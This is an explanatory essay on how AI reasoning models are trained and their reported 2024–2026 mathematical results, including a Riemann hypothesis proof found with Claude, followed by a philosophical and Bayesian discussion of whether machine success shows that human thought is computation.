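# What the success of AI reasoning models shows about general intelligence and human thought

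## What reasoning models are and what they have achieved

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained further, mostly by rewarding correct answers, to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024 and did well at competition mathematics for school students. Two years later, such models have settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, including the Riemann hypothesis. Philosophers and scientists disagree about what this success means for the study of the human mind, partly because they disagree about how the models work and how much help they had.

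### From predicting text to solving problems

Every reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, which is an artificial neural network: layers of simple units joined by connections, each connection carrying a numerical weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the making of a chatbot into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, cut into tokens (whole words or pieces of words). At each place in the text it computes how probable every possible next token is, given the tokens before it:

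P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

An optimization algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough of these adjustments, the network will put most of the probability on "be" after "To be or not to". To produce new text, the software picks a probable token, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text.

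Nearly all current language models use the transformer, a design that turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list layer by layer. At every layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from other tokens, weighted by how relevant they are. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the numbers for "it" to reflect "class" and not "student".

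Pretraining produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it on example conversations and then on people's rankings of its responses. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that because pretraining rewards next-token prediction, the finished system does nothing but predict tokens. The pretraining objective shaped the network but does not fully describe what the network learned to compute, and post-training optimizes the network for other things.

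Beyond imitating text, a reasoning model is trained mainly to get answers right. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number, a piece of code that must pass tests or a formal proof. The model writes many attempts at each problem, the checker gives each attempt a reward (say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and the algorithm changes the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. This is reinforcement learning. It aims to raise the average reward over the model's own attempts, whether or not they resemble human text, and nobody has to supply the steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek published such a recipe in January 2025. Its experimental model R1-Zero, which had no worked solutions to imitate at this stage, went from about 16% to 71% on a demanding American school math competition. During this training, its chains of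 thought grew longer and began to include passages where it went back over earlier lines and corrected them.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token. It uses the same layers whether the next token is "the" or the answer to a hard sum, so a calculation that needs more successive operations than the layers can carry out will fail if the model has to answer immediately. Complexity theory gives provable bounds on what transformers can compute, and Millière and Buckner note that some problems are out of reach without a change to the architecture or the way it is run.

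Writing out steps changes how a language model is run, because each new token brings another full pass through the layers. The text also serves as a scratchpad, because attention lets later passes use partial results written down in earlier ones. In 2022, before anyone was selling reasoning models, researchers at Google found that prompting alone could improve a model's answers in this way. They put eight example problems in front of a school-level word problem. When the examples included the working as well as the answers, their largest model's success rate rose from about 18% to about 57%.

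A simple arithmetic problem shows how writing out intermediate steps helps a model. *A school buys 7 boxes of 24 pencils and gives 15 pencils to each of 9 classes. How many are left?* A model that has to answer immediately must do two multiplications and a subtraction in the single pass that produces the first token of the answer. A reasoning model might first write that 7 × 20 is 140 and 7 × 4 is 28, which makes 168 pencils. In the pass that produces "168", it only has to add two numbers it has already written. It then writes that 9 × 15 is 135, and in a later pass it uses the two written results to subtract 135 from 168, giving 33.

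Suppose this problem comes up in training and the model makes sixteen attempts. Ten reach the correct answer, 33. Four reach 153 because they subtract 15 pencils once instead of nine times, and two make a multiplication error. A common version of the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, here 10/16 or 0.625. Each correct attempt therefore counts as +0.375 and each wrong one as −0.625. The algorithm then adjusts the weights so that text like the correct attempts becomes more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. Over many problems, this favours habits of writing that tend to lead to correct answers, such as splitting up a product or checking a total. But the checker tests only the final number, so an attempt with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. This is one reason researchers dispute whether the written steps are the real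 cause of the answer.

### The record from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The company reported that o1 averaged 74% on the American competition that DeepSeek later used, while its earlier model GPT-4o averaged 12%. Other developers had their own reasoning models within months.

The next landmark was the International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025, a contest for the world's best school students. Its six problems are new each year and require full written proofs. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, reaching the gold-medal standard. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) dates rapid progress on unsolved problems from then. Olympiad problems, however, have known solutions, which talented teenagers find in a few hours.

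In 2026 the models began to solve problems that nobody had solved before. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, about eighty years old, on how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, was disproved in July. It held that a map built from polynomials can always be undone if a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. Roytburg describes the counterexample, a map whose determinant is −2 at every point but which sends three different points to the same place. It took 87 years to find, though routine algebra is enough to check it.

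Long proofs seemed harder for AI. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that same week that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. That assessment was out of date by the autumn. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow, and in October, as Williams recounts, it released 706 significant results at once.

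On 18 October, OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, followed the next day. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025, and the new proof covers all dimensions. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the proof on 26 October, describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that human experts still have to turn into understanding.

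### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a simple formula approximates how many there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is at most roughly the square root of x, apart from a logarithmic factor. Mathematicians usually state the hypothesis using the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex numbers s. In this form, the hypothesis is that every s at which the function equals zero has real part ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they are "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve it. Williams, who quotes the remark, adds that Tao had recently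 speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also establishes the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a conventional paper.

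The hypothesis is proved, but no human has read all of that, so confidence in the proof rests on the checking. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct. They confirmed that the code compiles and that the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted beforehand, is the right one. Two separate tools established that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, and two of these have been formally proved unable to accept a false one. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On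 25 November a group at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

The fullest evidence of what Alpöge and Claude each contributed to the proof is Alpöge's own announcement, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The plan was Alpöge's. He had prepared for this problem since his student days, and he had two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy" setting. He steered the work to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

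Alpöge gives one example of what he means. The proof grew out of an argument by Sergei Stepanov that settles an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which functions replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses derivatives to construct an auxiliary function that vanishes many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no derivatives, but the toy setting suggested a substitute called theta lifts, which are operations that carry a highly symmetric function from one setting to another. These might be chained together so that each link acts as one more derivative, but it was unclear how long the chain should be. Claude proposed about √X links for primes up to X, so that the construction grows without limit as the range of primes grows. Alpöge expected this proposal alone to astonish other mathematicians. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide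 to the Lean code, places these chains in the proof's one hard estimate, from which fairly well-understood steps lead to the hypothesis itself. Much of that estimate lies in automorphic forms on groups of higher rank, a field of which Alpöge says he has little mastery, and he announced the proof before he fully understood it.

Alpöge works for Anthropic and is describing his employer's product, and his account is a recollection rather than a log of the sessions. But it is specific, and many of its details support a sceptical reading. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims for language models, stresses that nobody simply typed in a request to solve the problem. He points to the months of expert guidance, and to Lean and its library, which hold more than two million lines of mathematics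 that people wrote over many years. He is right on both points. He also judges that current AI could not have done it alone, but the evidence for this is weaker, because no one has reported a serious attempt at the same proof without Alpöge.

An episode from August suggests that the amount of steering varies a good deal from case to case. Staff at Anthropic set a research version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it unintentionally produced a new result about the zeta function, and Alpöge and a colleague examined the work to understand what it had found. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* called this the first major advance by AI on the distribution of the primes, and also said, correctly at the time, that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

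So the Riemann proof is evidence about a model working with an expert, and only indirectly about what a model can do by itself. Even on the most cautious reading, the model supplied ideas at the hardest point of a famous problem, in a field where its human partner could not have supplied them. It had been trained on text that people wrote and with rewards for right answers, and its performance is still uneven where answers are harder to check. Human mathematicians prove theorems with brains that evolved for other purposes, after reading a tiny fraction of the text the model was trained on.

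## What it means to say that human thought is computation

One could draw at least three conclusions about human thought from a machine that proves theorems, and they differ greatly in strength. The weakest, the sufficiency claim, is that some computation can produce reasoning as good as a person's, however people themselves reason. Computationalism is the stronger view that human thought is itself a kind of computation. The strongest, the shared-method claim, is that people and reasoning models reach their answers by the same kind of procedure.

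Each claim implies the weaker ones. Reasoning models run on digital computers, so any procedure they follow is a computation. If people solve some problems by the same kind of procedure, then people compute too, at least on those problems. If human reasoning is a computation, then at least one computation produces human-level reasoning.

Even if a program can produce the same results as human thought, it doesn't follow that human thought is computation. A soap film stretched across a bent wire loop settles into a shape that keeps its area as small as possible. A program can find the same shape by dividing the surface into small triangles and adjusting them until the total area stops shrinking. But the film is just responding to surface tension, and few people would call that computing. Some critics of computationalism see the brain in roughly this way, as a physical system in continuous interaction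 with the body and its surroundings. If they are right, computationalism would be false even if a program could match every human proof.

Computationalism could also be true while the shared-method claim is false. One program may sort a list of names by swapping neighbours until none are out of order. Another may split the list in two, sort each half and merge the results. Both compute the same sorted list, but by different methods. Human thought could likewise be a computation quite unlike the one inside a language model.

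### Turing's definition of computation

The standard definition of computation comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 analysed what a person does when calculating by rule with pencil and paper. A Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite alphabet. A scanner reads one cell at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. A fixed table specifies, from the state and the cell's contents alone, whether the scanner writes a symbol, erases one or moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next.

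A very small machine of this kind can add 1 to a binary number by following steps that require no understanding of what the digits mean. Its scanner starts at the right-hand digit. If the cell contains 1, the scanner changes it to 0, moves one cell left and applies the same rules again. If the cell contains 0 or is blank, the scanner writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), the machine changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve).

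Turing argued that if a person can carry out a step-by-step procedure on symbols, some machine of this kind can too. Michael Rescorla, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, reports almost universal agreement on this. Turing also proved that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. Programmable computers work on this principle. But Turing machines cannot compute most functions from whole numbers to whole numbers. Each machine's table is a finite list of instructions, so all the possible tables would fit into one endless numbered list, and there are too many functions for any such list.

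Computationalists hold that the mind is literally a computing system. They do not believe that it contains a tape like a Turing machine's, and they allow for limited memory, many operations at once and steps that involve chance. Their view also does not require the mind to be programmable like a laptop, since most Turing machines can do only one job.

### Simulated storms and pocket calculators

A weather service's computer can simulate a storm hour by hour, but the storm itself doesn't appear to compute anything, because its air and water just move as heat and pressure make them move. A pocket calculator does compute. When someone keys in 7 × 24, it enters states that stand for those numbers, and its designers arranged the circuits so that these states lead to one that stands for the product.

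The fact that a computer can simulate something does not show that the thing itself computes. Polger and Shapiro give the example of digestion in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization* (2023). One can describe a stomach as a function that takes undigested food as input and produces digested food as output, but this is a poor reason to regard stomachs as computers.

The philosopher John Searle applied the distinction to the brain in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990). He thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain, given a precise enough description of the brain's operations as a set of steps, but only in the sense that a computer can simulate the New York stock market. A full simulation would include everything the person says and writes, including proofs, so Searle in effect accepted the sufficiency claim even though he rejected computationalism.

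A simulation may or may not reproduce the thing it simulates. A simulated storm produces no rain, but a phone app that simulates a pocket calculator does multiply. If thought consists entirely of computation, a good enough simulation of a thinker would think, just as the app multiplies. If it doesn't, the simulation might not think.

### Symbols and networks

*Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo, 2026) describes computationalism as a cluster of positions that disagree about what kind of computation best explains the mind. On the classical version, thinking applies rules to symbols, much as Turing's machine does. Jerry Fodor, its most influential defender, proposed that people think in an inner "language of thought". In this language, mental words for "John", "loves" and "Mary" combine into a mental sentence, and the rules of thinking operate on its structure.

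This explains two features of human thought. People can think indefinitely many new thoughts, because a finite vocabulary yields endless combinations. And anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, because both thoughts use the same parts. Fodor also thought it explained how a physical thing can be rational. A rule that takes "P or Q" and "not P" and produces "Q" depends only on the shapes of the symbols, yet it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. A machine can follow such rules, so a brain could too.

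The rival version, connectionism, models the mind as a neural network, the kind of system that underlies language models. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The network stores what it has learned across many weights instead of in separate symbols. Connectionists regard this as closer to biology, although the units in the best-known networks output continuous values while real neurons fire in discrete spikes. Critics have long doubted that networks can account for logical reasoning. Connectionists dispute Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 argument that a network that can think that John loves Mary will also be able to think that Mary loves John only if it implements a symbol system.

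The two versions are compatible to some extent. A digital computer is physically a network of simple units called logic gates, and nearly all artificial neural networks run as programs on such computers. Similarly, the brain might be a network at one level of description and a symbol system at a higher one. Reasoning models have features of both. Their weights store what they learned in training, but their chain of thought is a string of discrete symbols that they generate and then use as input. Their success therefore does not show which version fits people better.

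### Functionalism

Philosophers often discuss computationalism together with functionalism, but computationalism is about the processes of thought, while functionalism is about what makes something a mental state of a given type. Functionalists hold that a state's role makes it the type of state it is. That role consists of what causes the state, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states. Pain, for example, typically results from damage to the body and makes the sufferer pull away and want the pain to stop. For a functionalist, any creature with a state in that role is in pain, whatever its body is made of.

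Hilary Putnam combined the two views in 1967 by proposing that mental states are states of a probabilistic automaton, roughly a Turing machine whose steps involve chance. Computationalists don't have to be functionalists, as Fodor pointed out, though many philosophers still assume they do. A computationalist can hold that people think by manipulating inner symbols and that a thought is about water partly because of its causal links to water outside the thinker's head. A functionalist can also hold that roles define mental states but that a process more like the soap film's fills those roles in people.

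### Marr's levels and multiple realizability

In 1982 David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. The highest covers what problem the system solves and why that is the right problem for the task. The middle level covers how it represents the input and output, and by what procedure it gets from one to the other. The lowest covers the physical machinery. A school that buys 7 boxes of 24 pencils can find the total in different ways:

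| Marr's level | Person with pencil and paper | Simple binary chip |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Multiply 7 by 24, because the boxes hold equal numbers | The same |
| Representation and procedure | Decimal digits: 7 × 20 = 140, 7 × 4 = 28, total 168 | Binary digits: 24 + 48 + 96 = 168 |
| Machinery | Brain, hand and paper | Transistors |

The chip's procedure works because 7 is 1 + 2 + 4, and moving a binary number's digits one place to the left doubles it. The person and the chip match at the highest level but differ at the other two.

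The sufficiency claim concerns only the highest of Marr's levels, since it requires a machine to solve the problem, by any procedure. The shared-method claim concerns the middle level. Computationalists hold that human thinking has a true description at the middle level, even if nobody has found it yet. Marr's terms can mislead, because he called the highest level "computational". David Chalmers has objected that computation in the ordinary sense includes the intermediate steps, which Marr assigned to the middle level. Two systems that match at Marr's computational level may therefore perform different computations.

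Multiplication also illustrates multiple realizability, the idea that different mechanisms or materials can carry out the same function. Brass gears or a clerk with pen and paper could carry out the chip's procedure. Putnam used this idea to argue against identifying mental states with brain states. If a mammal and a mollusc can both be in pain even though their brains differ greatly, then pain is not one particular kind of brain state.

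Most philosophers accept this argument, but Polger and Shapiro think it owes much of its appeal to the comparison with computers. Programs can run on different hardware, and people assume that minds can too. They reply that thinking may resemble computing without being computing, and that even if brains do compute, their computations need not be multiply realizable, meaning able to be carried out in different materials. Colombo, by contrast, argues that computationalism does imply that mental states could exist in other materials, so evidence against multiple realizability would also count against computationalism.

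The success of reasoning models shows that chips can find proofs, just as they can multiply. It does not resolve this dispute, which is about the mental states through which a mathematician arrives at a proof, and whether anything without a brain like ours could have those states.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, made the classic claim about what machines and minds have in common. They proposed in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Such a system combines physical patterns, called symbols, into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can designate an object, which means that the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave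 in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate one of the system's own processes, which the system can then carry out. General-purpose computers closely fit this description.

Newell and Simon used "general intelligent action" to mean behaviour with the same scope as human action, suited to the system's goals and the demands of its environment. They used "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence, and "necessary" to mean that any system that shows general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system.

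A successful program supports the sufficiency half of the hypothesis much more than the necessity half. It proves that some symbol system can do the task. It also gives some support to the claim about every large enough system, because symbol systems are universal machines in Turing's sense, and each can imitate the successful one if it has enough memory and time. But the necessity half is a claim about everything intelligent, including people, and no number of working programs can establish how people think.

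Newell and Simon used artificial intelligence to test whether symbol processing is sufficient for general intelligence, and looked to psychology for evidence that it is necessary. Psychologists had people think aloud while solving problems, and analysis of what they said supplied many of the ideas for a program called the General Problem Solver. Researchers could then compare such programs with human behaviour. Newell and Simon also cited the lack of any equally specific rival theory, an argument that is much weaker since the rise of neural networks.

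In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's program Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic, and one of its proofs was simpler than the original. This showed that applying rules to symbols is enough to prove those theorems, but not how Whitehead and Russell had found their proofs. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a far greater achievement, but it doesn't show how human mathematicians find proofs either.

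A machine could bear on the necessity claim only by refuting it. If a transformer had general intelligence and were not a physical symbol system, the hypothesis would be false. But it is hard to decide whether a transformer is a physical symbol system. The computer that runs it certainly is, and the chain of thought consists of symbols. It is far from obvious, though, that the numbers inside the network, where most of the computation happens, include anything Newell and Simon would have counted as symbols.

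### Does everything compute?

Computationalism is informative about people only if some things do not compute. On the usual account, which is simple and natural, a physical object carries out a computation when someone can match the object's physical states to the computation's states so that they follow one another in the same order. Putnam, who had introduced computationalism but had since become a critic of it, and Searle both argued that almost everything computes on this account.

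An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows how little this requires. As a rock warms in the morning sun, its temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3 degrees. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock passes through 0, 1, 0, 1, like a circuit that keeps reversing its own output. Putnam generalized this in 1988, arguing that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of states) that has no inputs or outputs.

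Searle argued that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matched the structure of WordStar, a word processor of the time. By the same argument, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. Computationalism would then be true but trivial, and so would the shared-method claim, because the wall would also be carrying out the methods mathematicians use.

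Searle also concluded that being a 0 or a 1, unlike having mass, depends on an observer, because a physical state counts as a symbol only if someone treats it as one. In The New York Review of Books, he distinguished this argument from his better-known Chinese room argument, which was meant to show that manipulating symbols does not by itself give them meaning.

Several philosophers, including Chalmers and Jack Copeland, reply that a system performs a computation only if its states would also have followed the program in other circumstances. If someone had pressed 8 instead of 7, the calculator would have shown 192. If the rock were at temperature T in the evening, it would cool, and the supposed 0 would not lead to a 1. This requirement answers the claim that a wall runs every program, but it still allows rocks and storms to perform some computations.

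Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account is stricter. On this account, a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose parts have functions, and its own function is to process states according to a rule that doesn't depend on what material carries them. A rock doesn't compute, because its parts have no functions. A stomach's parts do have functions, but a stomach doesn't compute either, because digestion depends on the chemistry of food. A calculator meets all the conditions. The account also explains why a calculator can make an error but a rock can't. A calculator has a function, and it fails to perform that function if it shows 169 for 7 × 24.

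In 2024, Piccinini and Neal Anderson added another test. Each physical state that counts as a 0 must carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the 0 itself does. The rock fails this test too, because its exact temperature shows how far along the sequence it is, and a 0 alone does not. Others use meaning to distinguish systems that compute from those that don't. In *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Shagrir holds that laptops and nervous systems compute because their states have semantic properties, which rocks, stomachs and hurricanes lack.

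Searle expected such replies. He granted that a tighter definition could probably exclude the wall, but thought this would not help because someone would still have to treat the states as symbols. Piccinini's answer depends on whether functions are objective. Searle accepted as fact that hearts pump blood, but Piccinini needs the stronger claim that pumping blood is what hearts are for, and a similar claim about neurons. Biologists routinely make such claims, so Piccinini has the stronger argument, although philosophers still disagree about what makes these claims true.

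On the mechanistic account, computationalism is a claim about the brain that could turn out to be false. As Colombo explains, it is true only if one of the brain's biological functions is to manipulate features of nerve impulses, such as their rate or timing, according to a step-by-step procedure. A program that proves theorems can provide at most indirect evidence that the brain does this.

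## When a machine's success counts as evidence about the mind

In probability theory, the strength of indirect evidence depends on how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a pupil hands in the right answer to a hard sum. She would probably have the right answer whether she worked it out or copied it from a good student at the next desk, so it barely helps to decide between the two explanations. If both pupils wrote the same strange wrong answer, copying would be the better explanation, because two children working separately rarely make the same strange mistake.

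Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, puts this in a formula:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a view are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, before considering the evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the view is true divided by its probability if the view is false. If a view starts at even odds and the likelihood ratio is 4, the odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. If the evidence is equally probable either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however impressive the evidence is.

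A machine's success supports a view of the mind only to the extent that the view gave more reason to expect that success than its rivals did. Computationalists can point out that they expected machines to reason one day, but this supports their view only if their opponents had less reason to expect it.

### A worked example

The table below applies the rule to four hypotheses about human thought, using invented priors and likelihoods. "Success" means that machines come to reason roughly as well as people on hard problems, about when and how they actually did.

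| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of success if true | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: thought is computation, and feasible machines can learn it | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.66 |
| B: thought is computation, but out of reach of such machines | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| C: thought is not computation, yet machines can match its output | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.26 |
| D: thought is not computation, and no machine can match it | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

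The four products add up to 0.227, the overall probability of success, and dividing each product by that total gives the posterior. Success is far from certain even under hypothesis A, because engineers may fail to build a machine that is possible. It also has a small probability under B and D, because people can wrongly judge that a machine has succeeded. For example, the tests might cover less of human reasoning than they seem to, or a human partner might have done more of the work than people realized.

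People have held views close to each of the four hypotheses. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, holds something close to A. According to *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued for something like B in 2024, saying that thought may well be computation but that nobody could feasibly rebuild it. Searle held a version of C. René Descartes held a version of D in 1637, when he declared it inconceivable that a machine could arrange words to answer meaningfully whatever anyone said to it.

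Computationalism is true under both A and B, so its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.73. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. Success has a probability of 0.275 if computationalism is true (0.165 divided by 0.60) and 0.155 if it is false (0.062 divided by 0.40), a ratio of about 1.8. Multiplying the prior odds of 1.5 (0.60 to 0.40) by this ratio gives odds of about 2.7, or a probability of about 0.73.

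The sufficiency claim does much better. It is false only on D, so its probability rises from 0.80 to 0.99. The shared-method claim is almost certainly false outside A, since people and successful machines can hardly use the same procedure if thought is not computation or if machines cannot learn it. Suppose that half of A's prior, or 0.15, goes to the version where people and models share a method, and that success is equally likely on both versions. The shared-method claim then rises to 0.33, but the claim that people and models compute in different ways rises by the same amount, so the odds between the two remain even.

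### How well non-computational views predicted success

The final probability of computationalism depends heavily on one of the invented numbers, the probability of success if C is true. If that number is 0.5, the same as for A, the probability of computationalism rises only to 0.62. If it is 0.1, the probability rises to 0.88. If it is above about 0.54, success counts slightly against computationalism, because half of computationalism's prior probability belongs to B, and success was very unlikely if B is true.

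Searle accepted that a computer could simulate the brain, so his followers can argue for a high probability that machines would succeed even if thought is not computation. Whether engineers succeed by 2026 then depends on chips, data and money, which are the same either way. Computationalists can answer that Searle was talking about a simulation built from an exact description of the brain, which the developers of reasoning models did not have. They trained networks on text and rewarded right answers. If thinking is really a continuous interaction of brain, body and surroundings, it seems lucky that such a simple method reproduced its results.

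But success on C would take less luck than it seems. The training text is a product of human thought, so a network that predicts it well will pick up many of the patterns in that thought, whatever process produced them. Rewards for right answers then favour any procedure that works. Machines have also matched people before by using different methods. In *What do Large Language Models tell us about ourselves?*, Bengio and Conitzer recall Deep Blue, the IBM computer that reached superhuman chess by searching through far more possible moves than any human player could. It showed that efficient search is enough for great chess, although strong players search less and make up for it with better intuitions. All this suggests that success is not much less probable on C than on A, and that it supports computationalism only modestly.

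Some philosophers had published views that made this success unlikely. Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, quotes two of them. In 2002 Peter Carruthers saw "principled reasons" why neural networks could not explain the structured thinking of humans and other animals. In 2010 Richard Samuels wrote that there were "no remotely plausible connectionist accounts of human reasoning". Because these statements were written before the outcome was known, they are better evidence of what a view predicted than anyone's memory. But both concern neural networks, not computation in general. A philosopher who doubted networks could still believe, as Fodor did, that the mind computes with symbols. The success of networks therefore weakens an argument that some computationalists used against others, but it doesn't weaken the position of critics who reject both the network and symbolic versions of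 computationalism.

### Why failure has to count too

If success would raise the probability of a view, failure has to lower it. This follows from the mathematics, because the prior is always the average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each outcome was. In the example, computationalism would have fallen to 0.56 if machines had failed:

0.227 × 0.73 + 0.773 × 0.56 ≈ 0.60

The two changes go in opposite directions and differ in size. Failure was more likely than success, so we would have learned less from it. Computationalists could also still have defended hypothesis B after a failure.

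For decades programmers tried to write down rules for seeing, understanding language and reasoning, with poor results. Many people concluded that "computers are not brains, and brains are not computers", as Agüera y Arcas and Manyika recall in *AI Is Evolving*. Anyone who accepted those failures as evidence against computationalism has to accept AI's later success as some evidence for it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes two extreme positions. One is that success on tasks that seem to need thought guarantees that a model has the corresponding mental capacities. The other is that no amount of success would show this, because the way the models achieve it rules out real cognition. The second position is consistent, but the same principle prevents its defenders from also using a model's mistakes as evidence. If they would have dismissed a right answer, they learn nothing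 from a wrong one, so their whole case has to come from how the models work.

How much an error shows about intelligence depends on what kind of system made it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to people, so such errors do not by themselves disprove general intelligence. A failure that would be strong evidence against a person's intelligence may be nearly as probable in a capable machine as in an incapable one, which would put the likelihood ratio close to 1 and make the failure weak evidence. By the same reasoning, an excellent score on an IQ test does not show broad ability outside the test.

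Agüera y Arcas complains that sceptics hold machines to a stricter standard than people. In an interview with Crockett, *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he recalls a public debate with the AI scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had argued that language models lack common sense. He gave her three or four of the questions that models supposedly failed for this reason, and she got one wrong too. His point is fair, but his own standard is too lenient. He thinks the success of language models vindicates a theory about the brain, but he also says that they make mistakes in logic "just like us", because they solve logic problems with language as people do. If both right and wrong answers count as evidence that models resemble people, neither can test that claim. A proper test would compare which problems people and models get wrong, and in what way.

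### Adjusting a view after the fact

Defenders of almost any view can revise it to fit a surprising result. After machines succeed, a supporter of hypothesis C might say that C, properly understood, had always implied that they would. This revised version gives success a probability of 1 instead of 0.3, but it covers only the 30% of C on which machines succeed, so its prior is 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.06. Multiplying 0.06 by 1 gives the same product as before, and so the same posterior of 0.26. The revision raises the posterior only if the supporter wrongly combines the new likelihood with the old prior of 0.20. C would then rise to 0.54, and computationalism would fall to 0.45 on evidence that ought to support it.

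People rarely write down their priors in advance, so it is hard to tell whether they later revise them honestly or for convenience. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, gives an example in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with Mounk. In 1986 he and two colleagues showed that a network could learn the meanings of words in a toy problem, and they expected vision and language to follow soon. By the early 1990s, however, networks could read the amounts on cheques but could not reliably recognize a bird in a photograph.

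Hinton says that the networks mainly needed more data and computing power, but the researchers did not know this at the time. When they suggested that a thousand times as much might help, critics treated it as an excuse. The critics' suspicion was reasonable, because a defender can answer every failure by asking for a bigger network. The suggestion deserves credit because people eventually tested it by building much bigger networks, which could have failed but worked. Hinton now says they actually needed a million times as much.

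How much credit the early view deserves also depends on how definite it was. Looking back on the interview with Hinton in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) thinks that the power of today's language models was implicit in Hinton's approach "only in a vague way", and that neither Hinton nor anyone else fully grasped it until much later. A vague expectation that networks would one day do something impressive raises the probability of this particular success only a little.

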